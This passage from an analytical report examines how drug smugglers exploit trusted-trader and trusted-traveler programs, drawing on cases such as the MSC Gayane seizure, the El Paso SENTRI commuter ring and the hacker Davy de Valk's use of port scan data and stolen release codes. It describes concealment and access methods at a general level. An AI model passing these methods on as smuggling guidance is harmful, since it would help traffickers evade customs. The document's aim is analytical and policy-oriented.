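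Jackson and colleagues' results fit this rule. If every attacker applied, 30 percent of attackers became trusted. The lane still helped slightly when half the public applied and 40 percent of travelers became trusted, but it had no benefit when only a quarter of the public applied and 20 percent of travelers became trusted.

If half of all loads are trusted, roughly CTPAT members' share of US imports by value, and officers inspect 1 percent of trusted loads and 5 percent of others, they would inspect 3 percent of loads overall. If a third of smuggled loads traveled as trusted, about the highest estimate the seizure figures suggested, officers would inspect 3.7 percent of smuggled loads. If two-thirds did, they would inspect 2.3 percent. Officers could therefore still inspect smuggled loads at an above-average rate despite a good deal of abuse, although the share of imports by value is only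 a rough substitute for the share of loads.

A trusted-trader program would outperform uniform inspection only if CBP spent the time it saved on inspecting other shipments. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) sets the same condition for trusted-traveler programs. If the savings go into shorter queues or a smaller staff, any smuggler in the trusted lane makes the program worse than uniform inspection at the old rate, because inspections elsewhere don't improve to offset the loss.

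The share of smugglers in the lane can also change. In the worked example, any smuggler who can get status for less than $1 million has a reason to do so, and if enough can, s will eventually exceed m. The most important assumption is therefore how the cost of the cheapest route to status compares with what the status is worth before customs takes it away. Stricter vetting may make a front company more expensive to set up, but it probably has much less effect on the price of bribing someone who already works for a certified firm.

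## Bribed and threatened employees of certified carriers

Bribing someone who already works for a vetted company can cost very little. In a 2024 New York case, prosecutors alleged that flight attendants received $1,000 to $2,000 for every $60,000 in drug cash they carried through an airport lane for airline crew, according to Fox Business' *Flight attendants use security privileges to smuggle millions in drug money*. Threats can cost even less, and they work on people who would refuse a bribe. Truck drivers, sailors and airline staff have moved contraband while they or their employers held trusted status, but it is often unclear how much choice they had.

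### Truck drivers at the Mexican border

The 2009 Associated Press story about the reserved lane at Laredo was mainly about drugs. Officers looked at the cargo of only about one enrolled truck in ten, yet they found several large loads of marijuana. Fox News, which carried the full story, gives two examples from that April. In Laredo, officers found three tons within 24 hours in trucks carrying auto parts across two bridges. Five days later, agents in El Paso found more than four tons in one tractor-trailer, also hauling auto parts. Heavy Duty Trucking's *C-TPAT Program Leaves Carriers Vulnerable to Drug Smugglers* (2009) puts the total at 13 tons in three weeks that spring. In July, the program's director asked members in a bulletin to redouble their efforts against smuggling.

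Mexican trucking companies made up 6 percent of the program's 9,500 members but had half of its 71 security violations over two years. That is about 6 violations per 100 Mexican carriers, compared with 0.4 per 100 other members. But most of the other members were not driving trucks across the main drug route into the United States. A fairer comparison would be with uncertified Mexican carriers using the same bridges, but the Associated Press gave no figures for them.

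It is also hard to tell whether things have improved since. GAO's figures for fiscal 2020 to 2024 average about 13 incidents a year for certified carriers on the Mexican border, compared with about 18 violations a year in the 2009 story. But CBP probably counted a narrower set of incidents in 2009, because its total for all members was only 71 in two years, while GAO's was about 440 a year.

The story doesn't establish what the drivers in the April seizures knew. Some may have taken money, and others may not have known what was in their trailers. Stephen Flynn, a security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Associated Press that drivers faced a choice between a bribe and a bullet, known in Spanish as *plata o plomo*. He said they did not feel safe turning down bribes, whatever security agreements their employers had signed with the US government.

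Critics also argued that certification put drivers in danger. The government kept the list of members secret, but some firms advertised their membership to win business, so smugglers could tell whose drivers to approach. Dave McIntyre, a former director of a homeland security center at Texas A&M University, said the system "just tells the bad guys who to target." John Chaffin, a trade lawyer near San Diego, described a Mexican trucking company that wanted to join but then pulled out. He suspected that drug gangs were pressuring members to help them. Mexico's customs agency had also heard from exporters who worried in 2008 that organized crime was targeting certified companies.

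This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Mexican authorities suspected that drug gangs had killed Gerardo Medrano Ibarra, the owner of a certified trucking company in Aguascalientes, in July 2008. The murder was unsolved, and nothing in the story connects it to his company's certification. Nobody compared firms that advertised with firms that didn't. Advertising may not have mattered much, since anyone near the World Trade Bridge could see which trucks used the reserved lane.

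Defenders of the program replied that certified firms watch their trucks. Daniel Hastings, who owned a customs house with offices at five Texas border crossings, cited cases in which a Mexican carrier noticed that one of its trucks had made an unscheduled stop on the way to the bridge and phoned US customs. Leonardo Varela, who ran 54 trucks from Reynosa, had a guard at the gate, cameras around the yard and an employee who tracked the trucks by computer. He was building a larger yard with 128 cameras and said he did not fear the smugglers.

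Hastings did not say how many such calls there were, and his business depended on trade moving quickly. Tracking also misses drugs loaded at the factory, and it relies on the person watching the screen being honest and unafraid. Its advantage over vetting the driver is that the dispatcher sees the same unexpected stop whether the driver took a bribe, gave in to a threat or was robbed.

### The crew of the MSC Gayane

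The best-documented case of corrupt employees at a certified carrier is that of the *MSC Gayane*, a container ship that arrived in Philadelphia in June 2019 with about 20 tons of cocaine. Its operator was Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), a CTPAT member that has since become the world's largest container line. The ship had called at ports on the west coast of South America and was heading for Rotterdam by way of Panama, the Bahamas and Philadelphia.

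Traffickers recruited four of the crew in Montenegro before they boarded. One was Aleksandar Kavaja, the ship's electrician, who had worked for MSC since 2015. Buenos Aires Times' *How a cocaine-smuggling cartel infiltrated the world’s biggest shipping company* (2022), a Bloomberg investigation, describes the approach using US court records. Five days before Kavaja was due to join the ship, a stranger stopped him outside a coffee shop in the port of Bar and told him, "We know who you are, we know who your family is." Kavaja took the phone the stranger offered him. He would get $50,000, nearly a year's pay, if he followed orders, but he and his family would be at risk if he refused.

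Bosko Markovic, the chief officer, seems to have had different reasons. He had been with MSC for 11 years and earned $108,000 a year, according to FreightWaves' *20 tons of coke = 40+ years in prison*. Prosecutors said he acted out of "profit and greed" and expected more than $1 million. He and the other three then recruited four more men on board, bringing the group to eight of the 22 crew members. FreightWaves' *Cracking the case of the containerized cocaine* reports that an indictment also accused members of the ring of intimidating other sailors.

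Speedboats brought the cocaine to the ship at night while it was at sea. A federal agent's affidavit describes six boats on the way south from Panama to Peru and eight more on the way back, and loadings that took 30 to 40 minutes each. The crew lifted the drugs aboard with the ship's crane, put them in containers of legitimate cargo and closed the containers with fake seals.

Markovic's job made this much easier. He set the crew's schedule, so he could put the conspirators on duty together. He was also in charge of the cargo plan. Bloomberg reported that the officers' access to container data helped them choose boxes that had spare room and that customs was less likely to search on arrival.

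Federal agents had been investigating cocaine on MSC ships for some time. Agents and the Coast Guard boarded the *Gayane* as it entered Delaware Bay on June 16, and more than 100 agents were waiting when it docked the next morning. CBP's port director had all 4,000 containers taken off the ship and inspected. Inspectors found 39,525 pounds of cocaine in seven of them, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. CBP Seizes MSC Gayane following Cocaine Bust* (2019).

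All eight men pleaded guilty. Markovic received seven years. Vladimir Penda, the fourth engineer, received five years and ten months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *MSC Gayane Crew Member Sentenced to 5+ Years for Conspiracy*. Three other men recruited on board received five years each. The eight sentences totaled 50 years, according to FreightWaves' *Shipping giant MSC faces more fallout from cocaine cases*, which leaves about 22 years combined for Kavaja and the other two men.

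Goran Gogic, the former heavyweight boxer accused of coordinating the shipments, took longer to reach court. The Drug Enforcement Administration announced charges against him in *Montenegrin National Charged with Maritime Narcotrafficking of Over 20 Tons of Cocaine* (2022). He pleaded guilty to a drug charge in November 2026 and probably faces 10 to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Ex-boxer Goran Gogic pleads guilty to drug charge* (2026).

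MSC's certification may have contributed little to the scheme. Bloomberg wrote that the status lets carriers avoid long screenings and delays at US ports, but GAO's 2008 audit described only modest benefits for members other than importers. The cocaine was also in transit to Europe, in containers that US officers would have had little reason to open. The smugglers relied more on the crew and on the reputations of uninvolved companies whose containers they used.

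The case better illustrates the limits of the employee vetting that CTPAT requires. In a notice to customers that summer, MSC said it vetted employees, agents and business partners as the program required. But Kavaja was threatened four years after he joined the company, so even a perfect check when he was hired could not have revealed the threat, and no check before the voyage could have identified the four men whom the ringleaders recruited at sea.

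Jan Janse, the police chief for the port of Rotterdam, told Bloomberg that European officers had met MSC's management around 2016. They said that the Balkan Cartel, a group of trafficking gangs, was using a crewing agency to get corrupt sailors onto the company's ships, and warned that the authorities might start seizing ships. MSC says it has no record of such a meeting in Geneva that year. Janse believes the company did change agencies, and Dutch police then saw fewer cases of crews dropping cocaine into the sea near Europe. If he is right, checking the crewing agency helped in a way that checking individual sailors had not, although the traffickers later found another way in.

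### What the seizure cost MSC

Prosecutors made no allegations against MSC in the criminal case, and the company called itself and everyone in it victims in a letter to the court. William McSwain, who oversaw the case as US attorney until January 2021, told Bloomberg, "We certainly didn't see MSC as a victim in all ..." His former office was then preparing a civil case to make the company forfeit the ship or much of its value. MSC could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the smuggling or could not have foreseen it.

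CBP was separately seeking more than $700 million in penalties. The statutory rate is $1,000 per ounce of cocaine, which comes to about $632 million for the *Gayane*. Seizures earlier in 2019 from two other MSC ships, the *Carlotta* and the *Desiree*, account for the rest. The government had offered to reduce the penalties substantially if MSC agreed to new security measures, but the talks failed. MSC contested the penalties and argued that most of the *Gayane* cocaine could not have been loaded at sea, which would have reduced its employees' part in the crime. An official involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the argument contradicted the facts established in the crew's guilty pleas and sentencing. The dispute was still unresolved in December 2022.

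CBP suspended MSC's trusted status under CTPAT for a much shorter time, 90 days. *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated*, by the shipping-data firm Panjiva, reports that the agency restored the certification after completing its investigation. Panjiva found that MSC's US-bound cargo volume fell 5.6 percent in August 2019 from a year earlier, compared with 0.7 percent for all lines. MSC's shipments from Central and South America fell 38.6 percent.

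Panjiva thought that the suspension had hurt MSC's business. That is plausible even if certification did little to reduce inspections of MSC's cargo, because the program encouraged members to use certified partners. But the figures cover only a single month, just after the largest cocaine seizure in CBP's history, and some customers may have left because of news of the seizure or because they expected delays.

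MSC told the court that its extra security would cost more than $100 million from 2019 through 2024, according to FreightWaves' *How shipping giant MSC reacted to billion-dollar cocaine bust*. This would pay for guards, dogs, divers, containers with tamper alarms, and cameras that outside specialists watch remotely. *MSC Says Bloomberg Article on MSC Gayane Drug Bust Rehashes Old News* (Schuler, 2022) reports that the company later said it had spent far more than $50 million in 2022 alone. MSC had good reason to emphasize its spending while it was fighting penalties, and the totals don't show whether smuggling on its ships declined.

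In a much cheaper measure, MSC stopped using Montenegrin sailors on ships crossing the Panama Canal, a person familiar with the company's decisions told Bloomberg. This would have kept all four of the original *Gayane* recruits off the ship, but it would also have excluded many honest sailors, since MSC employed about 2,250 Montenegrins. Traffickers could respond by recruiting sailors of other nationalities. Three of the four men who joined the scheme on board were from Samoa or Serbia.

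### Flight attendants in the crew lane

The link between vetted status and smuggling is clearer in a case involving four flight attendants, because the employees themselves held the status. The US program Known Crewmember lets airline crew use a separate airport security lane. Crew do not normally have to have their bags X-rayed, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Four Flight Attendants Charged With Smuggling $8 Million in Drug Money*. An airline trade group and a pilots' union set up the program in 2011 to speed up screening for people who had already been extensively vetted.

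In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged four flight attendants with carrying drug money from New York to the Dominican Republic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Flight Attendants Charged In Connection With Smuggling Drug Money* puts the total at about $8 million. A money launderer gave them cash in New York, and they took it through the crew lane and handed it to the launderer's associates after landing. Access to that lane let them carry large sums past security "without that cash being seized," prosecutors wrote in a complaint quoted in KFBK's *Flight attendants accused of using security privilege to smuggle drug money* (2024).

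All three conditions for abuse hold here, since the launderer paid the attendants to exploit their lighter screening. The payments were small. Prosecutors attributed about $1.5 million in cash to each of three defendants. At the alleged rate, each would have earned between $25,000 and $50,000 over several years, while risking prison and the loss of a career. Published accounts of the case mention fees but no threats.

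After the launderer's arrest in about October 2021, the launderer and an associate agreed to cooperate, and investigators supplied government money for the attendants to carry. CBP officers had stopped one of the four attendants, Sarah Valerio Pujols, with $60,000 in her luggage in December 2019, but she was still working as a flight attendant when investigators used the launderer to build their case. The group's alleged smuggling continued until 2022.

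All four pleaded guilty in July and August 2024 to operating an unlicensed money transmission business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Flight Attendants Plead Guilty To Smuggling Drug Money*. They agreed to forfeit property involved in the offense, which carries up to five years in prison, and judges set sentencing dates between November 2024 and January 2025. Prosecutors had also charged them with entering an airport area in violation of security requirements, which carries up to ten years, but the pleas did not include that count.

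According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Jamaican man named Gaston Brown paid a JetBlue flight attendant to carry cocaine and drug money through crew checkpoints in Los Angeles and New York six times in 2015 and 2016. In 2022, another flight attendant pleaded guilty to trying to take fentanyl through the crew checkpoint in San Diego, where a random check caught her.

The Transportation Security Administration took full control of the program in 2023 and increased random checks. The added checks make the lane less useful to smugglers, for the same reasons as random cargo inspections, but also to everyone else who uses it. The American Airlines pilots' union became so frustrated that it threatened to stop using the program.

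### How often an insider is involved

These cases can't show how common corrupt employees are, since all of them came to light through seizures or informants. In 2025, the World Customs Organization (WCO) tried to estimate this for shipping. Its report, *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains*, covers 2,628 drug detections from 2023 and 2024, totaling 1,347 tonnes, 97 percent of it cocaine. WCO analysts judged that an insider had some part in 1,784 of the detections, or 68 percent, which accounted for 41 percent of the drugs by weight.

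The analysts did not have a confession or a conviction for each case. They mostly inferred an insider's involvement from the smuggling method. The 1,784 cases break down as follows:

| Method | Detections | Tonnes | Likely role of an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs among the cargo in a container | 767 | 378 | Providing shipping data or access to the container |
| Drugs in the container's structure | 752 | 66 | Providing access, though outsiders can sometimes get in |
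| Drops and transfers at sea | 108 | 71 | Crew handing over the drugs or putting them overboard |
| Drugs attached to the hull | 76 | 12 | Giving the ship's schedule to outside divers |
| Drugs in newly made vehicles | 22 | 4 | Hiding the drugs during shipment |
| Other | 59 | 17 | Various, including help from crew |

The inference is stronger for some methods than for others. Of the structural cases, 630 involved spaces in the rear walls of refrigerated containers. The WCO says outside criminals can reach many of these spaces, often with information from an insider. Divers can attach drugs to a hull without the crew's help. The cases at sea include 50 in which members of the public found drugs along coasts, and some of these drugs probably came from the same lost load. Under the extreme assumption that none of these 756 cases involved an insider, the share would fall from 68 percent to 39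 percent.

The WCO may also have missed some insider cases. It classified 169 large seizures from banana containers as ordinary concealment because it could not connect them to an insider, but it thought many probably involved one. Counting all 169 as insider cases would raise the insider share of detections to 74 percent and the share by weight from 41 to 58 percent. So insiders probably played a part in a large proportion of the detected cases, but the 68 percent figure is much less exact than it looks.

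Some summaries made the finding sound firmer or changed its meaning. The World Customs Organization's *Unprecedented scale of criminal infiltration of global cargo supply chains* (2025), the press release for the study, says investigators "found" an insider's involvement in over two-thirds of detected shipments. It also seems to attribute 85 percent of seizures to insiders targeting containers, but in the study that figure is the share of all maritime detections that involved containers. The World Shipping Council's *From campaign to trusted partnership* (2025) describes the 68 percent as a share of smuggling methods.

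The study also can't show how often certified firms employ these insiders. It covers port workers, drivers, ships' crews and container yard staff, but doesn't record whether their employers held AEO or CTPAT status. The data come mainly from Western Europe. Only 13 of the 1,519 container cases attributed to insiders involved shipments bound for North America, partly because public reports of individual seizures there are limited.

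In one method in the study, port workers deliberately exploit lower scrutiny by moving drugs from a container that customs is likely to inspect into one from a lower-risk origin. The WCO counted 15 such cases, 12 of them in Antwerp. Moving the drugs takes several workers acting together, and the company whose container receives them may not know about it.

### Bribes, threats and background checks

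The WCO says that insiders act "under duress or for profit", but it does not estimate how many act for each reason. The difference matters for vetting. A background check may reveal a criminal record or an association with traffickers, and regular checks on employees' finances might reveal a bribe. In Bar, residents told Bloomberg that they could guess which sailors were in the cocaine trade from their Maseratis and new houses overlooking the sea. But background and financial checks may reveal nothing about a driver who cooperates because someone has threatened his children.

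A truck driver in Ecuador told the BBC, in an interview quoted by the WCO, that those who refused to let smugglers use their containers could "leave the job or end up dead." Replacing that driver with someone with an even cleaner record would not help, because the gang could threaten the replacement too. Higher wages would not help much either. They might make some workers less open to bribes, although Markovic's salary did not stop him.

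Many cases involve both bribery and threats. Kavaja was offered money and threatened in the same conversation. Accepting the money would have made it harder for him to go to the police later, which may be one reason traffickers offer it to people they could simply frighten. Defendants facing long sentences have an incentive to exaggerate threats, and prosecutors have an incentive to emphasize greed, so court records are a poor basis for estimating how many employees acted under duress.

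Limiting what any one person can do for a smuggler probably helps more with threatened employees. In the talks over MSC's penalties, the US government wanted the company to rotate crews more often and give them polygraph tests. Rotation makes it harder for traffickers to know who will be on a ship, and for a chief officer to assemble a group he trusts. A polygraph test before departure might have exposed some of the men recruited in Montenegro, but not those recruited during the voyage. Cameras monitored from shore might have detected the loading, and traffickers would find it harder to threaten monitors they could not identify.

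Tracking trucks works in a similar way. In April 2024, a truck carrying bananas to the port of Guayaquil in Ecuador stopped for two hours at a service station, where smugglers probably loaded the 2.5 tonnes of cocaine that officers later found. In Hamburg that September, a driver told to take a container to a testing facility took it to a warehouse instead, intending to swap the 2.1 tonnes of cocaine inside for bananas. Someone tracking either truck could have noticed the stop or detour without knowing anything about the driver. The WCO also describes two cases in which ships' crews noticed something wrong and alerted the authorities, so employees can help stop smuggling too.

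CTPAT's rules have moved partly in this direction. In 2019, U.S. Customs and Border Protection added requirements that all members have a code of conduct and start an internal investigation as soon as they learn of a security breach. A code may discourage an employee who is considering a bribe, but it does little to protect one who has been threatened. An investigation could do more if it leads the firm to change who has access to cargo or to move a threatened employee to another job. But the firm must first learn of the threat, and a driver may not report it if doing so could cause his employer to lose its certification.

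## Firms and travelers used without their knowledge, and stolen identities

Drivers can't report drugs they don't know are in their cars, as they could report a smuggler's threat. In 2010 and 2011, a marijuana ring took advantage of this on the border between Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and El Paso, Texas, by hiding its loads in the cars of commuters who belonged to SENTRI. The US government had checked these commuters' backgrounds and correctly judged them low-risk, so a stricter check would have approved them too.

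### The El Paso commuters

Ana Isela Martinez Amaya lived in Juárez and taught at a school in El Paso that had named her teacher of the year. On May 26, 2011, she was driving to work with her six-year-old daughter when Mexican soldiers inspecting cars at random on their side of the bridge asked her to open the trunk. They found two bags she had never seen before, containing more than 100 pounds of marijuana, according to WVIA's *At Border, Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler*, a National Public Radio story. She spent more than a month in a Juárez jail.

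An FBI affidavit later explained how the bags got there. Lookouts watched the SENTRI lane for people who crossed at the same time every day, and a locksmith copied the keys to their cars. Accomplices put marijuana in the trunks at night in Juárez, and the ring took it out the next morning after the owners had parked in El Paso. KVIA's *How Traffickers Use Vehicle Identification Numbers To Plant Drugs In Cars* reports that the ring used the same locksmith every time. Another locksmith told the station that it is up to each locksmith to confirm that a customer owns the car, so one dishonest or careless locksmith could defeat that safeguard.

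SENTRI's rules made the trunk a better hiding place. Members must keep their belongings where officers can see them, so Martinez put her bags on the front seat and never used the trunk. The ring also relied on her regular schedule. Carlos Gomez, one of the two organizers, said on an FBI recording that he had been tracking her for almost a year and that she was "like a clock."

It took the authorities about a year to see the pattern. NBC 5 Dallas-Fort Worth's *Pot Smuggled Into U.S. Via Unsuspecting Commuters*, an Associated Press story, dates the earliest known case to July 2010, when a man told US officers that he had never seen the two duffel bags in his trunk. In January 2011, a doctor and a colleague reported suspicious bags in their car to Mexican authorities, who arrested them both and held them for several days. The drivers' stories were strikingly similar, but a guilty driver would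 also deny knowing about the drugs.

A chance conversation between two judges helped connect the cases, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Law-abiding travelers Duped into Smuggling Drugs Across Border* (2011), a reprint of a Houston Chronicle story. Ricardo Magallanes, a college student, turned down a plea deal after an officer found 112 pounds of marijuana in his trunk, and a jury convicted him. The judge, David Briones, doubted the verdict and mentioned this to a colleague as they walked to the parking lot. The colleague had just presided over a trial in which the jury acquitted another commuter with a border pass, a Ford sedan and duffel bags he couldn't explain. Briones later said in court that he thought an injustice had occurred, and federal agents apparently opened a new investigation.

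An informant who wanted a shorter drug sentence agreed to record Gomez. Eight days after Martinez's arrest, Gomez admitted on tape that he had planted the marijuana in her car and said the publicity had put the scheme on hold. Officers arrested the other organizer, Jesus Chavez, on June 30. Martinez went free after the FBI filed its complaint, and the US convictions of Magallanes and two commuters who had pleaded guilty did not stand. Chavez received 20 years in prison and had to pay his victims $140,000, according to ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers*. Gomez was still a fugitive at the time.

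Most of the ring's loads probably got through. US officers caught at least five drivers, and Mexican authorities found drugs in two more cars, which makes seven known loads. The FBI believed the ring moved hundreds of pounds a week for at least a year. At 200 pounds a week and 100 pounds a load, that would be about 100 loads, of which officers found 7 percent. Chavez admitted only to a conspiracy involving more than 1,000 kilograms, which is at least 22 loads, so officers could have found as many as a third.

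### Why good vetting makes innocence more likely

All of these commuters were formally certified, and the ring's lookouts picked them out of the SENTRI lane, so this is clearly a case of abused status. It is hard to say how common such cases are, because the US government doesn't track them and court records are a poor substitute. In 2009, prosecutors charged 3,846 people with drug trafficking in the region between El Paso and Houston, and all but 143 pleaded guilty. Most of them were presumably guilty, but two of the El Paso commuters also pleaded guilty, in exchange for less prison time.

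Prosecutors and jurors may underestimate how much vetting changes the odds that a driver who denies knowing about drugs in the car is telling the truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that among every million cars in the ordinary lanes, 99 drivers knowingly carry drugs and one carries them unknowingly. In those lanes, 1 percent of the drivers carrying drugs are innocent. In the SENTRI lane, background checks might cut the number of knowing smugglers to two per million, while rings that target the lane raise the number of unwitting ones to four. Two-thirds of the drivers carrying drugs would then be innocent. Stricter vetting that cut the knowing smugglers to one would raise the innocent share to four-fifths without stopping the four planted loads.

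Sources disagree about how often smugglers use unwitting drivers. Defense lawyers told inewsource (2023), a San Diego news site, that it happens more often than the government admits, while another inewsource (2023) article reported that experts consider it rare. US immigration officials had counted 29 cases of drugs hidden under unwitting drivers' cars in the San Diego area between July 2011 and about early 2015, according to KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border*. There were 12.6 million SENTRI vehicle crossings in 2013 alone, so that is roughly one known case per million crossings. But six of the 29 drivers had already passed inspection when the drugs were found, and the count can't include drivers who never noticed anything.

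The San Diego smugglers attached magnetic containers to the undersides of cars, which took only seconds and didn't require a key. Windshield stickers helped them find SENTRI members. The government had stopped issuing the stickers in 2013 because inspection booths no longer needed them, but many members had left theirs on. Removing the stickers makes members harder to pick out in a parking lot, but a lookout can still identify them by watching the SENTRI lane.

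After the El Paso case, CBP told National Public Radio that it would not change SENTRI, but it began warning commuters to check their trunks. The agency had a reasonable argument for keeping its admission process, since no interview or database search could have identified Martinez as a risk. More random inspections could have made the lane less attractive to the ring, but they would also have sent more innocent people to jail unless investigators took the drivers' explanations seriously.

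### Drugs in another company's container

Smugglers do much the same with shipping containers. In a method called rip-on/rip-off, they put drugs into a legitimate company's container, usually without the company's knowledge, and remove them before the container reaches the customer. The company's genuine name, trading record and paperwork may make customs less likely to open the container.

Vetting can do more in these cases than for commuters, because a certified firm's own guards and seals may stop some attempts. But much of a container's journey is outside the firm's control. Spanish authorities seized 862 kilos of cocaine in Valencia on September 27, 2026, in a container of cane sugar from Guayaquil, Ecuador. They suspect smugglers loaded the cocaine during the voyage, according to Crimesite's *Cocaïne op zee in container gestopt* (2026), a Dutch crime-news report. If they are right,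 better security at the sugar warehouse would have made no difference, whether or not the exporter was certified.

It can be hard to tell from a seizure who was responsible. Transport Online's *Belgische douane onderschept ruim 117 kilo cocaïne in container met chemisch product* (2026) reports that Belgian customs found 117 kilos of cocaine in sports bags inside a container of chemicals from Chile. Bags are easy to carry away, which fits rip-on/rip-off, where smugglers hide drugs in a firm's container without its knowledge and remove them before delivery. But a dishonest exporter could also use bags to look like a victim.

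When port workers move drugs into a container that came from a lower-risk place, as in the 15 cases in the WCO's insider study, the container gets less scrutiny because of its route. The method works even if the container's owner has no trusted-trader certificate, and the owner may never have done business in a cocaine-exporting country. Customs could give a higher risk score to containers that stood near high-risk ones, but in a busy port this would flag a great many more containers.

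### The hacker who looked for unscanned companies

Some traffickers pay for information about which legitimate shipments to use. Davy de Valk, a Dutch hacker, sold such information, according to *Inside Job*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). A Dutch court found that he could monitor how the port of Rotterdam scanned containers. He used the past scans of regular shippers to work out which companies customs rarely checked.

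To find a trusted firm, de Valk could look at shipments that an honest company had already sent. He could learn as much from them as from sending dozens of harmless test loads, at far lower cost. He also didn't need to know whether the company was certified, because he could see how often customs scanned its containers.

For one client, he chose a container used by Vinkaplant, a Dutch importer of tropical plants from Central America. He told the client it was easy to load and not too full. OCCRP doesn't mention any certification, so Vinkaplant should count as a company with a clean record. Nobody accused it of wrongdoing.

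The load never left Costa Rica. On February 14, 2020, police in the port of Limón noticed during a routine check that the container's weight did not match the declared figure, and they found 3.8 tonnes of cocaine packed among the ornamental plants. De Valk's scanning records concerned Rotterdam, so they were no help against a check in Limón. Comparing weights also works regardless of the shipper's reputation, but it would probably miss a much smaller load because declared weights are seldom exact.

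De Valk charged €500,000 for a package that included choosing the company and arranging for the client's own driver to collect the container in Rotterdam. For a load the size of the one in Limón, that comes to about €130 a kilo. Investigators learned of his role only after Dutch police broke into SkyECC, an encrypted phone service he used to talk to clients.

In 2022, the court sentenced de Valk to 10 years in prison for hacking and for aiding cocaine trafficking. He had claimed that he was researching a video game and had given his clients only bad information, which the court called "completely implausible." Paganini (2026) reports in *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking* that an appeals court reduced a hacker's sentence from 10 years to 7 in January 2026 because the appeal had taken so long. The hacker is almost certainly de Valk, since the original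 sentence, the hacking of a terminal in Antwerp and a 210-kilo cocaine shipment through Rotterdam all match his case. He has appealed again, according to SC Magazine UK.

### Release codes in Antwerp and Rotterdam

Smugglers who have hidden drugs in someone else's container must remove them before the owner opens it. Breaking into the container inside the port is risky, and some gangs have had people wait for days inside another container until the drugs arrived. With a stolen release code, a driver can pose as an employee of the haulage company due to collect the container and take it out through the gate.

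The codes were easy to steal because so many people saw them. Under the old system in Rotterdam, shipping lines emailed them to customers, and companies passed them along the logistics chain, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024). OCCRP reports that up to 10,000 people in a single shipping company could see such codes, and that criminals paid €20,000 to €300,000 for one.

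One corrupt employee can therefore be enough. Traffickers used to need a long chain of helpers in the port, from crane operators to customs inspectors. If an office worker supplies the code, the crane operator and the gate staff can do their jobs honestly and still hand over the container. The traffickers still need someone to collect it, and these extraction teams receive a cut of 7 to 15 percent, according to HSToday's *How Organized Crime Infiltrates the Ports of Europe*, which summarizes a report by the EU police agency Europol.

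De Valk's work in Antwerp shows how little inside help can cost. An office clerk at a terminal told Belgian police that someone had offered her €10,000 to insert a USB stick into her work computer. The malware on it gave de Valk access to the terminal's network in September 2020, and he was still active there the following April. A security consultant who reviewed the attack for OCCRP called it low-skill and said it would have set off plenty of alerts if anyone at the terminal had been looking for them. He could even have used the terminal's software to generate codes himself, though the court did not mention any trafficking attempts after this hack.

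Europol estimated, according to OCCRP, that traffickers had used stolen codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam since 2018, or at least 40 tonnes a year over about five years. Authorities seized almost 160 tonnes at the two ports in 2022. Experts thought this was less than a third of what came in, so the total may have been more than 480 tonnes. On these figures, code fraud accounted for less than a tenth of the trade. The true share could be much higher, because some drivers unload the drugs and then deliver the container to its rightful owner, who never learns that anything happened.

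Neither of the companies used in this fraud needs to be certified. The importer is useful if customs rarely opens its containers, and the haulage company only has to be the one due at the terminal. A code alone doesn't make customs less likely to scan the container, so code fraud is an abuse of trusted status only when the smugglers have also chosen a shipment that gets little scrutiny, as de Valk did.

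### What the ports changed

Both ports have moved from relying on codes to checking identities. Antwerp introduced its Certified Pick up system in 2021. IFPTA's *Certified Pick up in Port of Antwerp enters next phase* (2021) says that the first terminals to use it for collections checked each driver's port pass and a finger scan. The shipping line ONE's *Import Container Release Process* told customers that the system would be mandatory at all Antwerp terminals from January 15, 2024.

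Rotterdam's version, the Secure Chain, began with containers from Latin America on March 31, 2024. Companies use a shared digital platform to pass along the right to collect a container, and only the haulier at the end of the chain can pick it up. By early 2025, the system covered all intercontinental imports and had released more than 1.1 million containers, according to Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* (2025). Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025) reports that the port's deep-sea terminals now also match the driver's card to the registered haulier at the gate.

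Jan Janse, the port's police chief, said the measures had made Rotterdam "substantially more secure." That seems likely, since a thief can no longer use a code copied from an email, but Portbase, which runs the platform, gives no figures for fraud before and after. A corrupt employee at a freight forwarder could presumably still assign a container to a crooked haulier, but the platform would record who did it and which haulier came.

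The new systems are reliable only if the identities in them are. De Valk also tried to copy port workers' badges in Antwerp, but nobody knows whether he succeeded. A finger scan helps because the finger of an intruder with a copied badge won't match the records unless he can also change them.

Some containers are still outside the system because shipping lines on European routes were slower to join. By April 2026, only four of those lines had stopped using codes in Rotterdam and seven more were in a pilot, according to Port of Rotterdam's *11 shortsea shipping lines already embrace Secure Chain* (2026). The Loadstar, a logistics news site, pointed out that the Secure Chain does little about gangs who enter ports to take drugs out of containers. Europol and the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven warned in a 2023 report that smaller European ports were likely to become targets,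 according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*.

### Hijacked business numbers in Canada

Smugglers can also use a company's name without touching its cargo. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Trusted Trader Newsletter Winter 2026* (2026) describes one such fraud, which the agency calls "business number hijacking" after the number that identifies an importer. Livingston International's *CBSA warns about Business Number (BN) hijacking* dates the newsletter to March 13.

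An importer hires a carrier for an ordinary shipment. Criminals get the paperwork and alter a copy to fit a truckload of contraband on a similar route. The contraband reaches the border first and clears customs under the importer's name. The real goods arrive soon after with the original documents. Officers could then notice that the same shipment has apparently come twice, but the first truck has already left.

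So far, the agency has seen this only in road freight, though it warns that the method could work by air, sea and rail. It says similar frauds have occurred around the world in the last few years and that Australia calls the practice "piggy backing". The newsletter doesn't include the number of cases or whether any victim was certified. The agency sees a significant risk to trusted traders, and their names would be particularly useful to a smuggler. But the fraud could work with any importer whose record doesn't worry customs.

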